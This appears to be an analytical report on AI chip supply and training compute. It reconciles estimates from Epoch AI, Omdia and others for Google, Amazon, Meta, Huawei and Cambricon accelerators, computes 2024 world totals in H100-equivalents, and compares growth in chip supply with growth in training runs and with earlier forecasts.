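The v6e made up a tenth of the chips but more than a quarter of the computing power. At Epoch AI's prices, it provided about three times as much rated speed per dollar as either of the other two versions. The estimate of total computing power therefore depends heavily on when Google switched to the v6e. In January 2026, Epoch revised its model so that each new version replaced the old one more quickly. Across all years, its estimates rose by 36% for TPU computing power but only 5% for the number of chips.

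Adding up Epoch's quarterly intervals gives a range of 1.4 to 3.1 million TPUs for 2024, or 0.47 to 1.04 million H100-equivalents. The true range is probably narrower, because if Google bought fewer v5es than Epoch thinks, it presumably spent the money on other versions.

Omdia's estimate of 1.5 million TPUs, reported in TechRadar's *Chinese cloud giants bought more of Nvidia's flagship AI chips than anybody*, is near the bottom of that range. Omdia may have assumed that Google spent less. Data Center Knowledge's *Demand for Google's TPU Chips 'Challenges NVIDIA's Dominance'* (2024) reports that Omdia put TPU revenue for the year at $6 billion to $9 billion, and that its existing estimates were close to the lower figure. At $6 billion, 1.5 million TPUs would average $4,000 each, compared with Epoch's average of about $3,600. At Epoch's price, $6 billion would buy 1.65 million TPUs, so most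 of the gap between the two counts comes from spending rather than price.

Epoch's higher spending figure is better supported, because it uses Broadcom's own split between accelerators and networking. Omdia's $6 billion also included some of Meta's chips, so its estimate for Google alone was lower still. Part of the remaining difference may be due to timing, since Omdia counted chips Google had deployed and Epoch counts chips Broadcom had made.

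Epoch's table lists about 1.02 million TPUs for 2023, more than the 889,000 H100s that Nvidia sold. Most of the TPUs were v5es and even slower v4s, so all of them together had the computing power of only about 193,000 H100s.

### Amazon's Trainium and Inferentia

Amazon designs its own accelerators. It uses Trainium for both training and inference, and the older Inferentia for inference. Its main chip in this period, the Trainium2, has about two-thirds of an H100's rated speed. SemiAnalysis estimates that each one costs Amazon about $4,000.

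Epoch at first greatly overestimated how many Trainium2s Amazon had. In *AI Chip Sales Documentation*, You, Somala and Edelman (2025) used satellite images and Amazon's statements to estimate the number at two data-centre sites, in Indiana and Mississippi, that Amazon built for the AI company Anthropic. They estimated that the sites would together hold about 1.3 million Trainium2s by early January 2026. They assumed that this was about half of all Trainium2s, which gave a total of roughly 2.5 million. In a note in the January table, Epoch said it was "relatively confident" that Amazon had received more than 2 million by the end of 2025.

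Amazon (2026) announced on 5 February that 1.4 million chips had "landed". This could mean that they had been delivered or were already running, but 2.5 million is implausible either way. On 23 March Epoch AI cut its estimate to 1.4 million.

The original estimate had two errors. Epoch had expected the Indiana site to reach a million chips by the end of 2025, as Amazon had planned, but later put it at about 714,000, which lowered the total for the two sites to about 1.03 million. The original estimate also put the two sites' share of all Trainium2s at half, but the share was about three-quarters. Correcting only the first error would have lowered the estimate to about 2.1 million, so the second caused most of the overestimate.

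Epoch had seen better evidence from Morgan Stanley, which in early 2025 used TSMC's packaging allocations to forecast production of 1.1 to 1.4 million Trainium2s that year. You et al. thought this looked too low, but Epoch's revised estimate for 2025 is 1.1 million.

That leaves about 300,000 Trainium2s for 2024, equivalent to about 202,000 H100s. Epoch bases the 300,000 on a SemiAnalysis chart that shows production about four times as high in 2025 as in 2024. But the chart shows when chips were packaged, and Amazon launched the Trainium2 only in late 2024, so many of the 300,000 probably did not reach a data centre until 2025.

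The number of older chips is even less certain. The same SemiAnalysis chart implies that about 200,000 Trainium1s and Inferentias were made in 2024. Omdia estimated that Amazon deployed 1.3 million of its own chips of all kinds that year. Subtracting the Trainium2s would leave about a million older ones. The lower figure is possible, although Amazon was already using 80,000 Trainium1s that summer just to run Rufus, its shopping chatbot.

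This fivefold disagreement matters less for total computing power, because an older chip equals only about 0.19 of an H100. The two figures correspond to 38,000 and 192,000 H100-equivalents, which puts Amazon's 2024 total at 240,000 to 394,000. The January table gives 529,000 because it includes too many Trainium2s and uses the higher figure for the older chips.

### Meta's and Microsoft's chips

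Omdia estimated that Meta deployed 1.5 million of its own chips in 2024, as many as Google. Meta uses these chips, called MTIA, to run the models that select content and advertisements (Meta, 2026). In March 2026, more than a year after Omdia's estimate, Meta's *Four MTIA Chips in Two Years* (2026) put the number deployed at "hundreds of thousands". Omdia's estimate was therefore probably too high, since chips installed in 2024 would normally still be running.

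Some outlets reported Omdia's number with more certainty than it deserved. For example, Xataka On's *This Is How Many Chips Microsoft, Meta, and Tesla Purchased From Nvidia* stated as fact that Meta had already deployed 1.5 million.

Meta's spending is another, weaker reason for doubt. If all of the $987 million it spent with Broadcom in 2024 had gone on 1.5 million MTIAs, each would have cost about $660, less than Epoch's estimate of the cost of making a TPU v5e. That price is still possible, since Data Center Dynamics gives the second MTIA's power rating as 90 watts, compared with 225 for the v5e.

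Meta's chips are much slower than the H100. The second version is rated at 354 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or 0.18 of an H100. Meta (2023) rated the first at 102.4 trillion, or 0.05 of an H100. Joshi reports in *Meta AI Chip Targeted Recommenders* that the company decided not to use the first version widely. A million second-version chips would equal fewer than 180,000 H100s, and Meta probably had fewer than a million in March 2026 and fewer still at the end of 2024.

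Omdia estimated 200,000 Microsoft Maia accelerators for 2024, but little public evidence is available to check this number. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found no public evidence that Amazon, Meta or Microsoft had deployed its own chips at large scale, though at least Amazon turned out to have done so.

Omdia's error for Meta shows how hard it is to count chips that a company makes for itself. Nvidia has to report its revenue, so an estimate of its sales that was wrong by several times would imply an absurd price per chip. Meta doesn't sell its chips, and its payments to Broadcom are a much looser check. There is also no simple way to correct Omdia's figures, because they were about a quarter too low for the big cloud companies' Nvidia GPUs and probably too low for TPUs, but far too high for MTIAs.

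### Huawei and Cambricon

Huawei is the largest Chinese maker of accelerators. Its main chip in 2024 was the Ascend 910B, and it began making a faster one, the 910C, in small numbers. Epoch has no revenue model for Huawei, so it combines estimates from SemiAnalysis, the brokerage Bernstein, the Chinese news site 36kr, the *Financial Times*, Bloomberg and the US Commerce Department:

| Estimator | 910B, 2024 | 910C, 2024 | 910B, 2025 | 910C, 2025 |
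|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | 450,000 | 50,000 | 152,000 | 653,000 |
| Bernstein | 450,000 | None given | 350,000 | 350,000 |
| 36kr | About 400,000 | None given | None given | None given |
| *Financial Times* | 200,000 | None given | None given | None given |
| Bloomberg | None given | None given | None given | About 300,000 |
| US Commerce Department | None given | None given | 200,000 for all Ascends | Included at left |
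| Epoch's choice | 400,000 | 50,000 | 200,000 | 600,000 |

The Commerce Department's figure may cover only chips made entirely in China. Huawei had also been getting processor dies from TSMC and high-bandwidth memory from abroad, so a count limited to domestic production would miss many Ascends. The *Financial Times* figure for 2024 may have the same limit, but Epoch doesn't explain that figure.

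Published speeds for Huawei's 910B also vary, from 280 to 400 trillion 16-bit operations per second depending on the variant. Epoch doubles these to get 8-bit rates, which makes the average 910B equal to about 0.35 of an H100 and the average 910C about 0.77. This gives Huawei a total of 180,000 H100-equivalents for 2024, with an interval of 130,000 to 240,000. If Huawei made only 200,000 910Bs, the total would fall to about 110,000. Epoch's central figure is somewhat more than the 144,000 H100-equivalents from the roughly one million H20s that Nvidia sold in China that year.

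Output is easier to check for Cambricon, a much smaller designer in Beijing, because its shares trade in Shanghai and it publishes production figures. It made 127,673 chips in 2025, 409.84% more than in 2024, which implies 25,042 chips in 2024. Epoch treats all of these as Siyuan 590s, Cambricon's main accelerator, even though the production figure covers every product. The company sold about 39,000 chips in 2024, and Epoch counts the other 14,000 or so as small, cheap processors for devices outside data centres.

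That assignment is questionable, because Cambricon may have made some of the small processors in 2024 instead of selling them all from stock. But other evidence supports the result. Analysts independently estimated 25,000 to 26,000 Siyuan 590s. ByteDance reportedly bought about 20,000, or 80% of Epoch's total, which is close to the 79% of revenue that came from Cambricon's largest customer, which many observers think was ByteDance. A Siyuan 590 equals about 0.26 of an H100, so the year's output was equivalent to about 6,500 H100s.

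Epoch does not track the other Chinese makers. A newsletter by leonliao names several, including Alibaba's chip division T-Head and Baidu's Kunlunxin. It estimates that in 2025 T-Head shipped more accelerators than Cambricon and that Kunlunxin shipped about as many as Cambricon. If their 2024 sales were also close to Cambricon's, leaving them out hardly affects the world total.

### The world total for 2024

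The table combines these estimates with those for Nvidia, AMD and Intel. Its ranges for Nvidia, Google and AMD are sums of Epoch's quarterly intervals.

| Maker | Chips | H100-equivalents | Range | Share of computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 3.84 million | 3.32 million | 2.8–3.9 million | 65% |
| Google | 2.19 million | 0.73 million | 0.5–1.0 million | 14% |
| AMD | 0.48 million | 0.55 million | 0.4–0.7 million | 11% |
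| Amazon | 0.5–1.3 million | 0.24–0.39 million | No formal interval | 5–8% |
| Huawei | 0.45 million | 0.18 million | 0.13–0.24 million | 4% |
| Intel | Under 0.06 million | Under 0.03 million | Upper limit at list prices | Under 1% |
| Cambricon | 0.025 million | 0.007 million | No formal interval | 0.1% |
| Total | 7.5–8.3 million | About 5.1 million | About 4.5–5.7 million | 100% |

The range for the total assumes that errors for different makers are independent. Adding up all the low ends and all the high ends separately would give 4.1 to 6.3 million, but Epoch is unlikely to have overestimated every maker or underestimated every maker.

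Nvidia made about half of the chips but supplied nearly two-thirds of the computing power. Counting only Nvidia's and AMD's GPUs would miss almost half of the chips and about a quarter of the computing power.

The estimate for Amazon is the weakest. Epoch AI says it has less confidence in its Trainium estimates than in any others. Amazon has since disclosed a cumulative total for the Trainium2, but the 2024 share still depends on a chart of relative production. The estimate for Huawei is the next weakest. Epoch describes its intervals for the number of Ascends as "relatively unprincipled", and the lowest of the four published estimates for the 910B in 2024 is half the next lowest. There is fairly good evidence for Google's total spending, but not for its mix of TPU versions.

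The total leaves out Meta's MTIA and Microsoft's Maia chips. They would add about 380,000 H100-equivalents, or 7%, if Meta had deployed a million second-version MTIAs by the end of 2024 and each of the 200,000 Maias estimated by Omdia matched an H100. The true addition was probably much smaller, because Meta had fewer than a million MTIAs even in 2026.

Better figures for Amazon and Huawei would do little to narrow the range of estimates for the world total. Nvidia's sales are among the best documented, but they are so large that a 15% error would be about 500,000 H100-equivalents, roughly as many as Amazon and Huawei supplied together.

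## What do the shipments imply for the growth of training compute?

Nvidia sold enough chips in 2024 for far larger training runs than anyone attempted. One H100 can do about 3 × 10²¹ training operations in 90 days, so the 2.67 million H100s and H200s sold that year could together have done about 8 × 10²⁷. That is sixteen times Epoch AI's estimate of the compute used to train Grok 4, the largest known run as of spring 2026.

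Even so, training compute has grown faster than the supply of chips. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, while the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Developers made up the difference mainly by gathering more of the newest chips into single clusters (groups of chips that work on one task) and by training for longer.

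### From chips to operations

The compute that a cluster can put into a training run is:

FLOP = number of chips × peak rate × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak rate that goes into useful calculation. It is well below 100% because chips wait for data and parts of a large cluster often fail. At 40% utilisation, one H100 running for 90 days (7.8 million seconds) gives:

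989 × 10¹² × 0.40 × 7.8 × 10⁶ = 3.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

A cluster of 100,000 H100s would therefore do about 3 × 10²⁶ in one run.

Meta published enough about its Llama 3.1 405B model to test the formula. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token of text, so 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens require about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Meta used about 16,000 H100s, which would need 69 days at 40% utilisation, a rate within the 38% to 43% that Meta reported for this run.

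OpenAI has never disclosed how much compute it used to train GPT-4. SemiAnalysis reported in 2023 that OpenAI had trained the model on about 25,000 A100s for 90 to 100 days, at a utilisation of 32% to 36%. An A100's peak 16-bit rate is 312 trillion operations per second, so the midpoints of those ranges give 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5, released in early 2025, on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days.

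| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | H100s needed to do it in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | About 2.2 × 10²⁵ | 7,000 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 12,000 |
| GPT-4o | 1–5 × 10²⁵ | 3,000–16,000 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 2.6 × 10²⁶ | 86,000 |
| Grok 4 | About 5 × 10²⁶ | 163,000 |

The last column assumes 40% utilisation and 16-bit arithmetic throughout. The GPT-4.5 figure uses the middle of each of Epoch's two ranges. Combining the low ends gives 1.2 × 10²⁶ and the high ends 5.6 × 10²⁶, so GPT-4.5 could have matched Grok 4.

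The estimate of Grok 4's training compute fits the hardware xAI had. By March 2025, its Colossus data centre in Memphis held 200,000 H100s and H200s, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025). At 40% utilisation, those chips would have done 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 73 days.

Few public estimates exist for later runs, because the leading companies have disclosed little about their models since early 2025. The hardware would allow much larger runs. xAI's Colossus 2, the biggest known data centre in November 2026, had a capacity of 1.5 million H100-equivalents. A single run using all of it for 90 days could reach about 4.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, nine times the estimate for Grok 4.

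Utilisation is the least certain part of these conversions. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate the training costs of two Chinese companies. They assume utilisation of only 15% to 35% for ordinary training, partly because the H800 has slower links than the H100. For reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results, they assume 5% to 20%. Much of that work is generating text, which uses the arithmetic units poorly. At 10% utilisation, an H100 would contribute 0.8 × 10²¹ FLOP in 90 days, so a run with a lot of reinforcement learning needs many more chips than the table indicates.

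The number format can shift the result in the other direction. Training in 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers could get up to twice as many operations from the same H100s. The gain is smaller in practice because some steps still need more precise numbers and the chips have to wait for data.

### Growth in supply

Nvidia sold about 0.27 million H100-equivalents from February to December 2022, 1.1 million in 2023 and 3.3 million in 2024. After allowing for the missing January, sales grew a little less than fourfold in 2023, then threefold in 2024. The rise in 2023 was steeper when measured by quarter, from about 77,000 H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2022 to 450,000 a year later, nearly six times as many. In the last quarter of 2024 Nvidia sold 1.24 million.

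In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the world's supply of AI computing power had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022 (90% interval: 2.7 to 4.1), doubling every seven months. Epoch added up the H100-equivalents sold in each quarter and fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the totals. The slope of that line gives the growth rate. The interval comes from the slope's standard error, so it reflects how closely the quarterly totals follow the line but not the uncertainty in the sales estimates.

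Epoch AI's data for Nvidia start in 2022 and those for Google late that year, but those for AMD, Amazon and Huawei start only in 2024. The fit therefore counts their addition to the data as growth, even though some of their chips were already on sale. Epoch considers the effect minimal because it puts these makers at less than 10% of production in early 2024. In its January table, however, they account for a quarter of the computing power sold in the first three months of 2024. Epoch later cut its estimate for Amazon, which would lower that share, but probably not below 10%.

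The growth estimate could depend on which makers are included. Refitting the line to the 14 complete quarters in the January table gives 3.3-fold growth a year for Nvidia alone, the same as Epoch's published figure, and about 3.9-fold for all the makers together. Both results are within Epoch's interval. The Nvidia figure is safer because it covers the same company throughout.

Growth was much faster in 2023 than afterwards, so a single rate also describes this period poorly. In October 2026 Epoch AI published a new estimate, credited in its *Data Insights* to Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You. They estimated growth of roughly sixfold in 2023, when the H100 arrived and demand surged after ChatGPT, and about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The older table shows a similar rate for sales, 2.6-fold a year, from the first quarter of 2024 to the third quarter of 2025, when it covers every maker.

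Growth may have slowed further since. Epoch AI says the apparent slowdown is not statistically significant and could reflect a lull between chip generations, because Nvidia had recorded no sales of its new Rubin chips by July 2026. A change of generation can have a large effect on the computing power shipped in a single quarter. The computing power of the Google TPUs shipped by Broadcom doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents, although the number of chips rose by only about 65%.

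### Why an earlier estimate was lower

Before it had these sales data, Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of Nvidia's chips had grown 2.3-fold a year since 2019. That estimate was for the stock of existing chips, while the 3.3-fold estimate was for new sales. The two rates are the same when growth is steady, but a sudden rise in sales takes time to show up in the stock.

At the start of 2023, A100s and related chips made up 86% of the computing power in Epoch's older series. Nvidia's quarterly sales then rose almost sixfold, but the stock of computing power only about doubled by early 2024 because it already contained so many older chips. By late 2024, H100s and other Hopper chips made up 77% of the total, and the stock was growing faster.

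The older series also started from a larger base, which makes later growth look slower. It implies that Nvidia added the equivalent of 1.7 million A100s during 2022, while the January 2026 table has only about 730,000 A100s and A800s for that year. The older series also seems to subtract retired chips, since its total for Volta, the generation before the A100, falls by about a quarter between 2022 and 2024.

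The 2.3-fold rate still describes the stock of Nvidia chips from 2019 to 2024 reasonably well. But it is a poor guide to the supply available for new training runs after 2022, because chips sold in 2024 made up about three-quarters of the computing power sold since the start of 2022.

### Growth in clusters and training runs

A large training run depends more on the biggest clusters than on the total supply of chips. Pilz and colleagues collected public data on about 500 AI supercomputers that began operating between 2019 and early 2025, and fitted a trend to the 57 that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they started up. The computing power of these leading systems grew 2.5-fold a year, with a 90% interval of 2.4 to 2.7. The number of chips and the speed of each chip both grew 1.6-fold a year.

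The 16-bit speed of AI hardware as a whole has risen by about 36% a year, according to Epoch AI. Chips in leading clusters improved faster, by 60% a year, because the clusters' owners bought the best chips available.

Companies' leading systems grew 2.7-fold a year, compared with 1.9-fold for those of governments and universities. The company figure is more relevant to language models. Pilz and colleagues estimate that their data cover only 10% to 20% of the world's AI computing power and about half of the systems behind the 25 largest training runs. A missing record-setting system could change the estimated growth rate, although they think their sample is broadly representative.

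The largest sites have grown faster since then. Epoch AI finds that the record for a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. xAI's first Colossus reached 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024, and Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, reached 470,000 in December 2025. This trend is based on only about ten records over two years, so one delayed project could change it noticeably.

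| What grew | Period | Growth per year | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's stock of chips | 2019–2024 | 2.3-fold | Epoch AI |
| AI chips sold each quarter | 2022–2025 | 3.3-fold (2.7–4.1) | Epoch AI |
| AI chips sold each quarter | Since 2024 | 2.5-fold | Epoch AI |
| Leading AI supercomputers | 2019–2025 | 2.5-fold (2.4–2.7) | Pilz and colleagues |
| Leading supercomputers owned by companies | 2019–2025 | 2.7-fold | Pilz and colleagues |
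| Largest AI data centre | Since August 2024 | 3.3-fold | Epoch AI |
| Training compute of leading language models | Since 2020 | 5-fold (4–6) | Epoch AI |

Longer training runs explain part of the gap between the growth of clusters and the growth of training compute. Epoch AI estimates that the training time of leading language models has grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020. Multiplying that by the 2.7-fold growth of company clusters gives 3.8-fold, just below the low end of the interval for training compute. Another factor of 1.3 a year would bring the total to fivefold.

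Some of this factor could come from 8-bit training or better utilisation. Developers can also combine clusters. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* notes that Google trained Gemini 2.5 Pro across multiple clusters, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5. Errors in the estimates may also explain part of the remaining gap, since the three trends cover different periods and sets of systems.

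Epoch AI fits its fivefold yearly trend to models that ranked among the top five in training compute, which includes companies catching up with the leader, so the largest run can grow at a different rate. Training compute rose about 23-fold, or 3.8-fold a year, between OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, and xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025. Growth measured from GPT-4 looks slow because GPT-4 was well ahead of its rivals in 2023.

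### From GPT-4's cluster to 100,000 H100s

The growth of a single run can be split into factors:

FLOP = chips in existence × share in the cluster × speed per chip × duration × utilisation

The speed per chip depends on the number format. The table applies this formula to GPT-4's reported cluster and to 100,000 H100s, the size Colossus reached about two years later.

| Factor | GPT-4's cluster, 2022 | 100,000 H100s, 2024 | Growth |
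|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia data-centre chips in existence | About 2.2 million | About 5.5 million | 2.5-fold |
| Share of them in the cluster | 1.1% | 1.8% | 1.6-fold |
| Peak 16-bit rate per chip, trillion per second | 312 | 989 | 3.2-fold |
| Number format | 16-bit | 16-bit | None |
| Duration | 95 days | 90 days | 0.95-fold |
| Utilisation | 34% | 40% | 1.2-fold |
| Training compute | 2.2 × 10²⁵ | 3.1 × 10²⁶ | 14-fold |

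The numbers of chips in existence are rough because they come from dividing each generation's computing power in Epoch AI's older series by the speed of that generation's main chip, and the series probably has too many A100s. An error in these numbers would change the first two factors in opposite directions, but their product would still be four because the cluster grew from 25,000 to 100,000 chips.

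Faster chips made the largest contribution. An H100 does more than three times as much 16-bit arithmetic as an A100, so replacing GPT-4's A100s one for one with H100s would have more than tripled the computing power available. Longer training contributed nothing because the example assumes a 90-day run. Extending the run to 165 days, the top of Epoch's range for GPT-4.5, would raise the total growth from 14-fold to 26-fold.

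Computing power became more concentrated than the chip count suggests. GPT-4's cluster had about 1.5% of the computing power of all Nvidia's chips in 2022, while a cluster of 100,000 H100s had about 3.3% in mid-2024. The H100 cluster contained only the newest chips, whereas many of the chips elsewhere were A100s or older. A developer that gets new chips early can therefore scale up its training runs faster than the total stock of computing power grows.

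Switching to 8-bit numbers could have added to the total, but each new format gives only a one-time gain, while chip production can keep growing every year.

### What the other chips were doing

Most accelerators are never part of a record training run. The best-documented example is OpenAI, whose 2024 compute spending Epoch AI reconstructed from press reports about figures that the company had shown to investors:

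| Use of compute | Spending in 2024 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Final training runs of released models | About $0.5 billion | 7% |
| Experiments and other research and development | About $4.5 billion | 66% |
| Inference | $1.8 billion | 26% |

A final training run produces the version of a model that a company releases. Before that run, developers test ideas at smaller scales, generate training data and train models they never release. This work cost OpenAI about nine times as much as its final runs.

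To estimate the cost of the final runs, Epoch multiplied GPT-4.5's chips and training time by a rental price of $1.50 to $3 per H100-hour. The middle values put that run at roughly $390 million, most of the total. For the other models, Epoch started from estimates of their compute. For example, at 40% utilisation and $2 an hour, a GPT-4o run of 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP would have taken 16 million H100-hours and cost about $31 million.

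The total is uncertain, partly because the investor documents dated from September 2024 and so included projections for the last months of the year. They also listed $1 billion for research compute whose cost OpenAI was spreading over several years in its accounts. Epoch AI assumed a two-year period and counted $2 billion. Counting only the $1 billion would raise the final runs' share of research and development from 10% to 12%.

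OpenAI's estimated capacity suggests that the spending total may be too high. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 and 386,000 a year later. If capacity grew at a steady rate, the company would have used about 1.9 billion H100-hours in 2024. Spending of $6.8 billion would then mean $3.60 an hour, which is above Epoch's price range. OpenAI may have paid for more than chip time, or had more chips than Epoch estimates. Neither explanation would make final training runs a large part of the total.

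The pattern also holds at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which published their research spending when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu compared this spending with the estimated cost of the models the companies released. Final runs accounted for 22.6% of research compute at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI. MiniMax's share would fall to about 12% without its video models, whose training compute is especially uncertain.

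These are shares of spending. Final runs probably account for a higher share of operations, because they keep their chips busy while experiments lose time to failed jobs, debugging and waiting. If experiments had half the utilisation of final runs, a final run that took 10% of the budget would account for 18% of the operations.

Inference has taken a growing share of the supply. OpenAI spent about three-quarters of its compute budget on research and training in 2024 and about half in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Its total capacity grew 4.5-fold in 2025, to 1.74 million H100-equivalents. If OpenAI divided its capacity as it divided its spending, the share for research and training grew only about threefold.

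### Many owners, and chips still in boxes

The supply is also divided among many companies. At the end of 2024, OpenAI's 386,000 H100-equivalents were about 6% of all the AI computing power that chipmakers had sold since 2022. If final training runs took 7% of OpenAI's compute, they used less than 0.5% of the world's AI computing power, averaged over the year. The share was higher while a large run was in progress. Epoch's central estimate is that GPT-4.5 was trained on 63,000 H100s, or almost 2% of the world's AI computing power in mid-2024.

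The leading developers together do not control most of the supply. Epoch estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's AI lab and xAI used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The rest of the world's chips ran smaller developers' models, selected advertisements and social media posts, generated images and video, or did scientific work.

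Those 6.1 million were a larger share of the chips in operation if buyers take longer to install them. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by then, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If installation takes three months, about 16 million were running and the five developers used 38% of them. If it takes six months, only about 12 million were running and the five developers used just over half.

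CoreWeave reported that installation took about three months in May 2025 and only weeks by the end of that year. The full delay between Nvidia's sale of a chip and its use can be longer, because Nvidia often sells to a server maker first. A constant delay shifts the growth curve later but doesn't change the growth rate.

More chips do not automatically lead to a larger training run either. OpenAI had increased training compute about 100-fold with each whole-numbered generation of GPT, but Epoch AI describes GPT-5 as an exception and estimates that it took less training compute than GPT-4.5. A run 100 times as large as GPT-4's would have needed about 700,000 H100s for 90 days, nearly twice OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2024. By the end of 2025 OpenAI had enough chips, but the run would have used 40% of them, leaving much less for experiments and customers.

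### How long a run can outgrow supply

The compute used in a training run can grow faster than the supply of chips as long as the developer can use a larger share of them, run them for longer or get more computation out of each one. For training compute to keep growing fivefold a year while supply grows 2.5-fold, these changes must together contribute a factor of two every year.

Longer training runs currently contribute a factor of about 1.4 to the fivefold annual growth in training compute. This cannot continue for much longer, because a developer that spends too long on one run could have started later with better chips and methods and ended up with a better model. Epoch AI puts the economic limit at about nine months and expects leading runs to reach it around 2027, with a 90% interval of 2025 to 2029. If runs stopped getting longer, growth would slow to about 3.6-fold a year unless something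 else made up for it.

The run's share of the world's chips would have to provide the rest. The largest data centre held about 2% of all the computing power sold since 2022 in September 2024, and 2.4% in December 2025, so concentration in one place has risen only slightly. Suppose that a developer could eventually put 10% of the world's chips into one run, about four times the share of that largest site. Starting from the end of 2025, the time until it reached that limit would depend on how long runs kept getting longer:

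| | Share must grow each year by | Years until the run uses 10% of supply |
|---|---|---|
| Runs keep lengthening 1.4-fold a year | 1.4-fold | 4 |
| Runs stop lengthening | 2-fold | 2 |

The 10% share is generous, because OpenAI used about 10% to 15% of the world's operating chips for all purposes at the end of 2025. A training run of that size would have left it little for anything else. Better utilisation or a new number format could add about a year, since a doubling from either would replace one year of growth in the share.

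A developer can raise the limit by taking a larger share of the world's supply, and the leading developers have done so. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that spending on compute is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Their computing power should grow even faster, because each dollar buys more of it every year.

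In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated how long Anthropic and OpenAI could keep expanding their computing capacity faster than the world total. If they together used 20% of the world's AI compute, and their capacity grew fourfold a year while the total grew threefold, they would use about 80% within five years. If supply grew only 2.5-fold a year, the rate Epoch reported in October, they would reach that share in about three years.

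Construction could slow developers down before they run out of chips to buy. A developer can rent a few thousand GPUs, but one that needs a million has to wait for new buildings and power connections, and a gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build. Epoch AI expects these longer lead times to slow the growth of training compute, because companies must commit money to each increase in scale well before they know how well the last one worked. Training across several sites helps because no single building has to hold all the chips, but the company still has to find power for them.

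Once the leading developers have taken most of the supply, their total compute can grow only as fast as the chip industry's output. They could still make individual training runs larger for a while by cutting back on experiments or inference, but inference brings in much of the revenue that pays for the chips. For compute to grow fourfold a year, companies would then have to more than double their spending on chips and data centres every year, even as computing gets cheaper. Epoch AI expected that spending to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026.

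## How well did forecasts of chip supply hold up?

Most forecasts of AI chip supply from 2023 and 2024 were too low, and a few expected supply to reach its actual levels years later than it did. Chipmakers sold about 13.7 million H100-equivalents in 2025, 2.7 times as many as in 2024 and over ten times as many as Nvidia and Google sold in 2023. Forecasters mainly underestimated how fast TSMC would add packaging lines, partly because TSMC itself had underestimated demand. Forecasts for 2026 look more accurate, since companies now have the money to buy more chips than factories can make.

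### Supply in 2025 and 2026

Epoch AI's January 2026 count of more than 15 million H100-equivalents was out of date when it appeared, because the quarterly table behind it, *AI chip production*, covers Nvidia only up to 26 October 2025. Voronoi's *Ranked The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* puts the whole fourth quarter at about 4.5 million H100-equivalents. The totals below combine the two sources and use Epoch's later, lower estimate for Amazon's Trainium2.

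| Period | Nvidia | Google | All makers that Epoch tracks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1.1 million | 0.2 million | 1.3 million (Nvidia and Google only) |
| 2024 | 3.3 million | 0.7 million | 5.1 million |
| 2025 | 8.9 million | 2.8 million | 13.7 million |
| First half of 2026 | No separate figure | No separate figure | About 11 million |

The sum from 2022 to the end of 2025 is about 20 million, the same as Epoch AI's own total.

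The figure for 2026 is less direct. Epoch found that the total 8-bit computing power of all chips sold to date grew 2.6-fold in the year to the second quarter of 2026, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*. The total was about 12 million H100-equivalents in mid-2025, so it was about 32 million in mid-2026. Chipmakers therefore sold roughly twice as much computing power in the first half of 2026 as in the first half of 2025, which is slower than the 2.5-fold yearly growth Epoch reports since 2024. This result is rough because rounding in the 2.6-fold figure and any revisions to older quarters would change it.

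In the third quarter, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPUs, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, equal in computing power to 2 million H100s. That is over 50% more computing power than Nvidia and Google together added in all of 2023. If third-quarter sales by all makers only matched the average of the previous two quarters, the world total reached the equivalent of about 37 million H100s by the end of September.

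### Forecasts from 2023 and 2024

The table compares forecasts covered earlier with several longer-range ones, including a Wells Fargo model that The Next Platform published in 2024 and the chip section of Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*.

| Date | Forecaster | Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | AMD | Accelerator market in 2027 | Over $150 billion | Passed in 2025 |
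| June 2023 | DigiTimes | CoWoS wafers a month at the end of 2024 | About 20,000 | 35,000–40,000 |
| July 2023 | TSMC | AI processors' share of its revenue | Low teens in five years | Mid-teens in 2024 |
| August 2023 | *Financial Times* sources | H100s made in 2024 | 1.5–2 million | 2.67 million H100s and H200s sold |
| October 2023 | AMD | Its own GPU revenue in 2024 | Over $2 billion | Over $5 billion |
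| December 2023 | AMD | Accelerator market in 2027 | Over $400 billion | Open, but ahead of schedule |
| Early 2024 | Wells Fargo and The Next Platform | Year when data-centre GPU sales pass $100 billion | 2028 | 2024 |
| April 2024 | Intel | Its own Gaudi revenue in 2024 | Over $500 million | Below $500 million |
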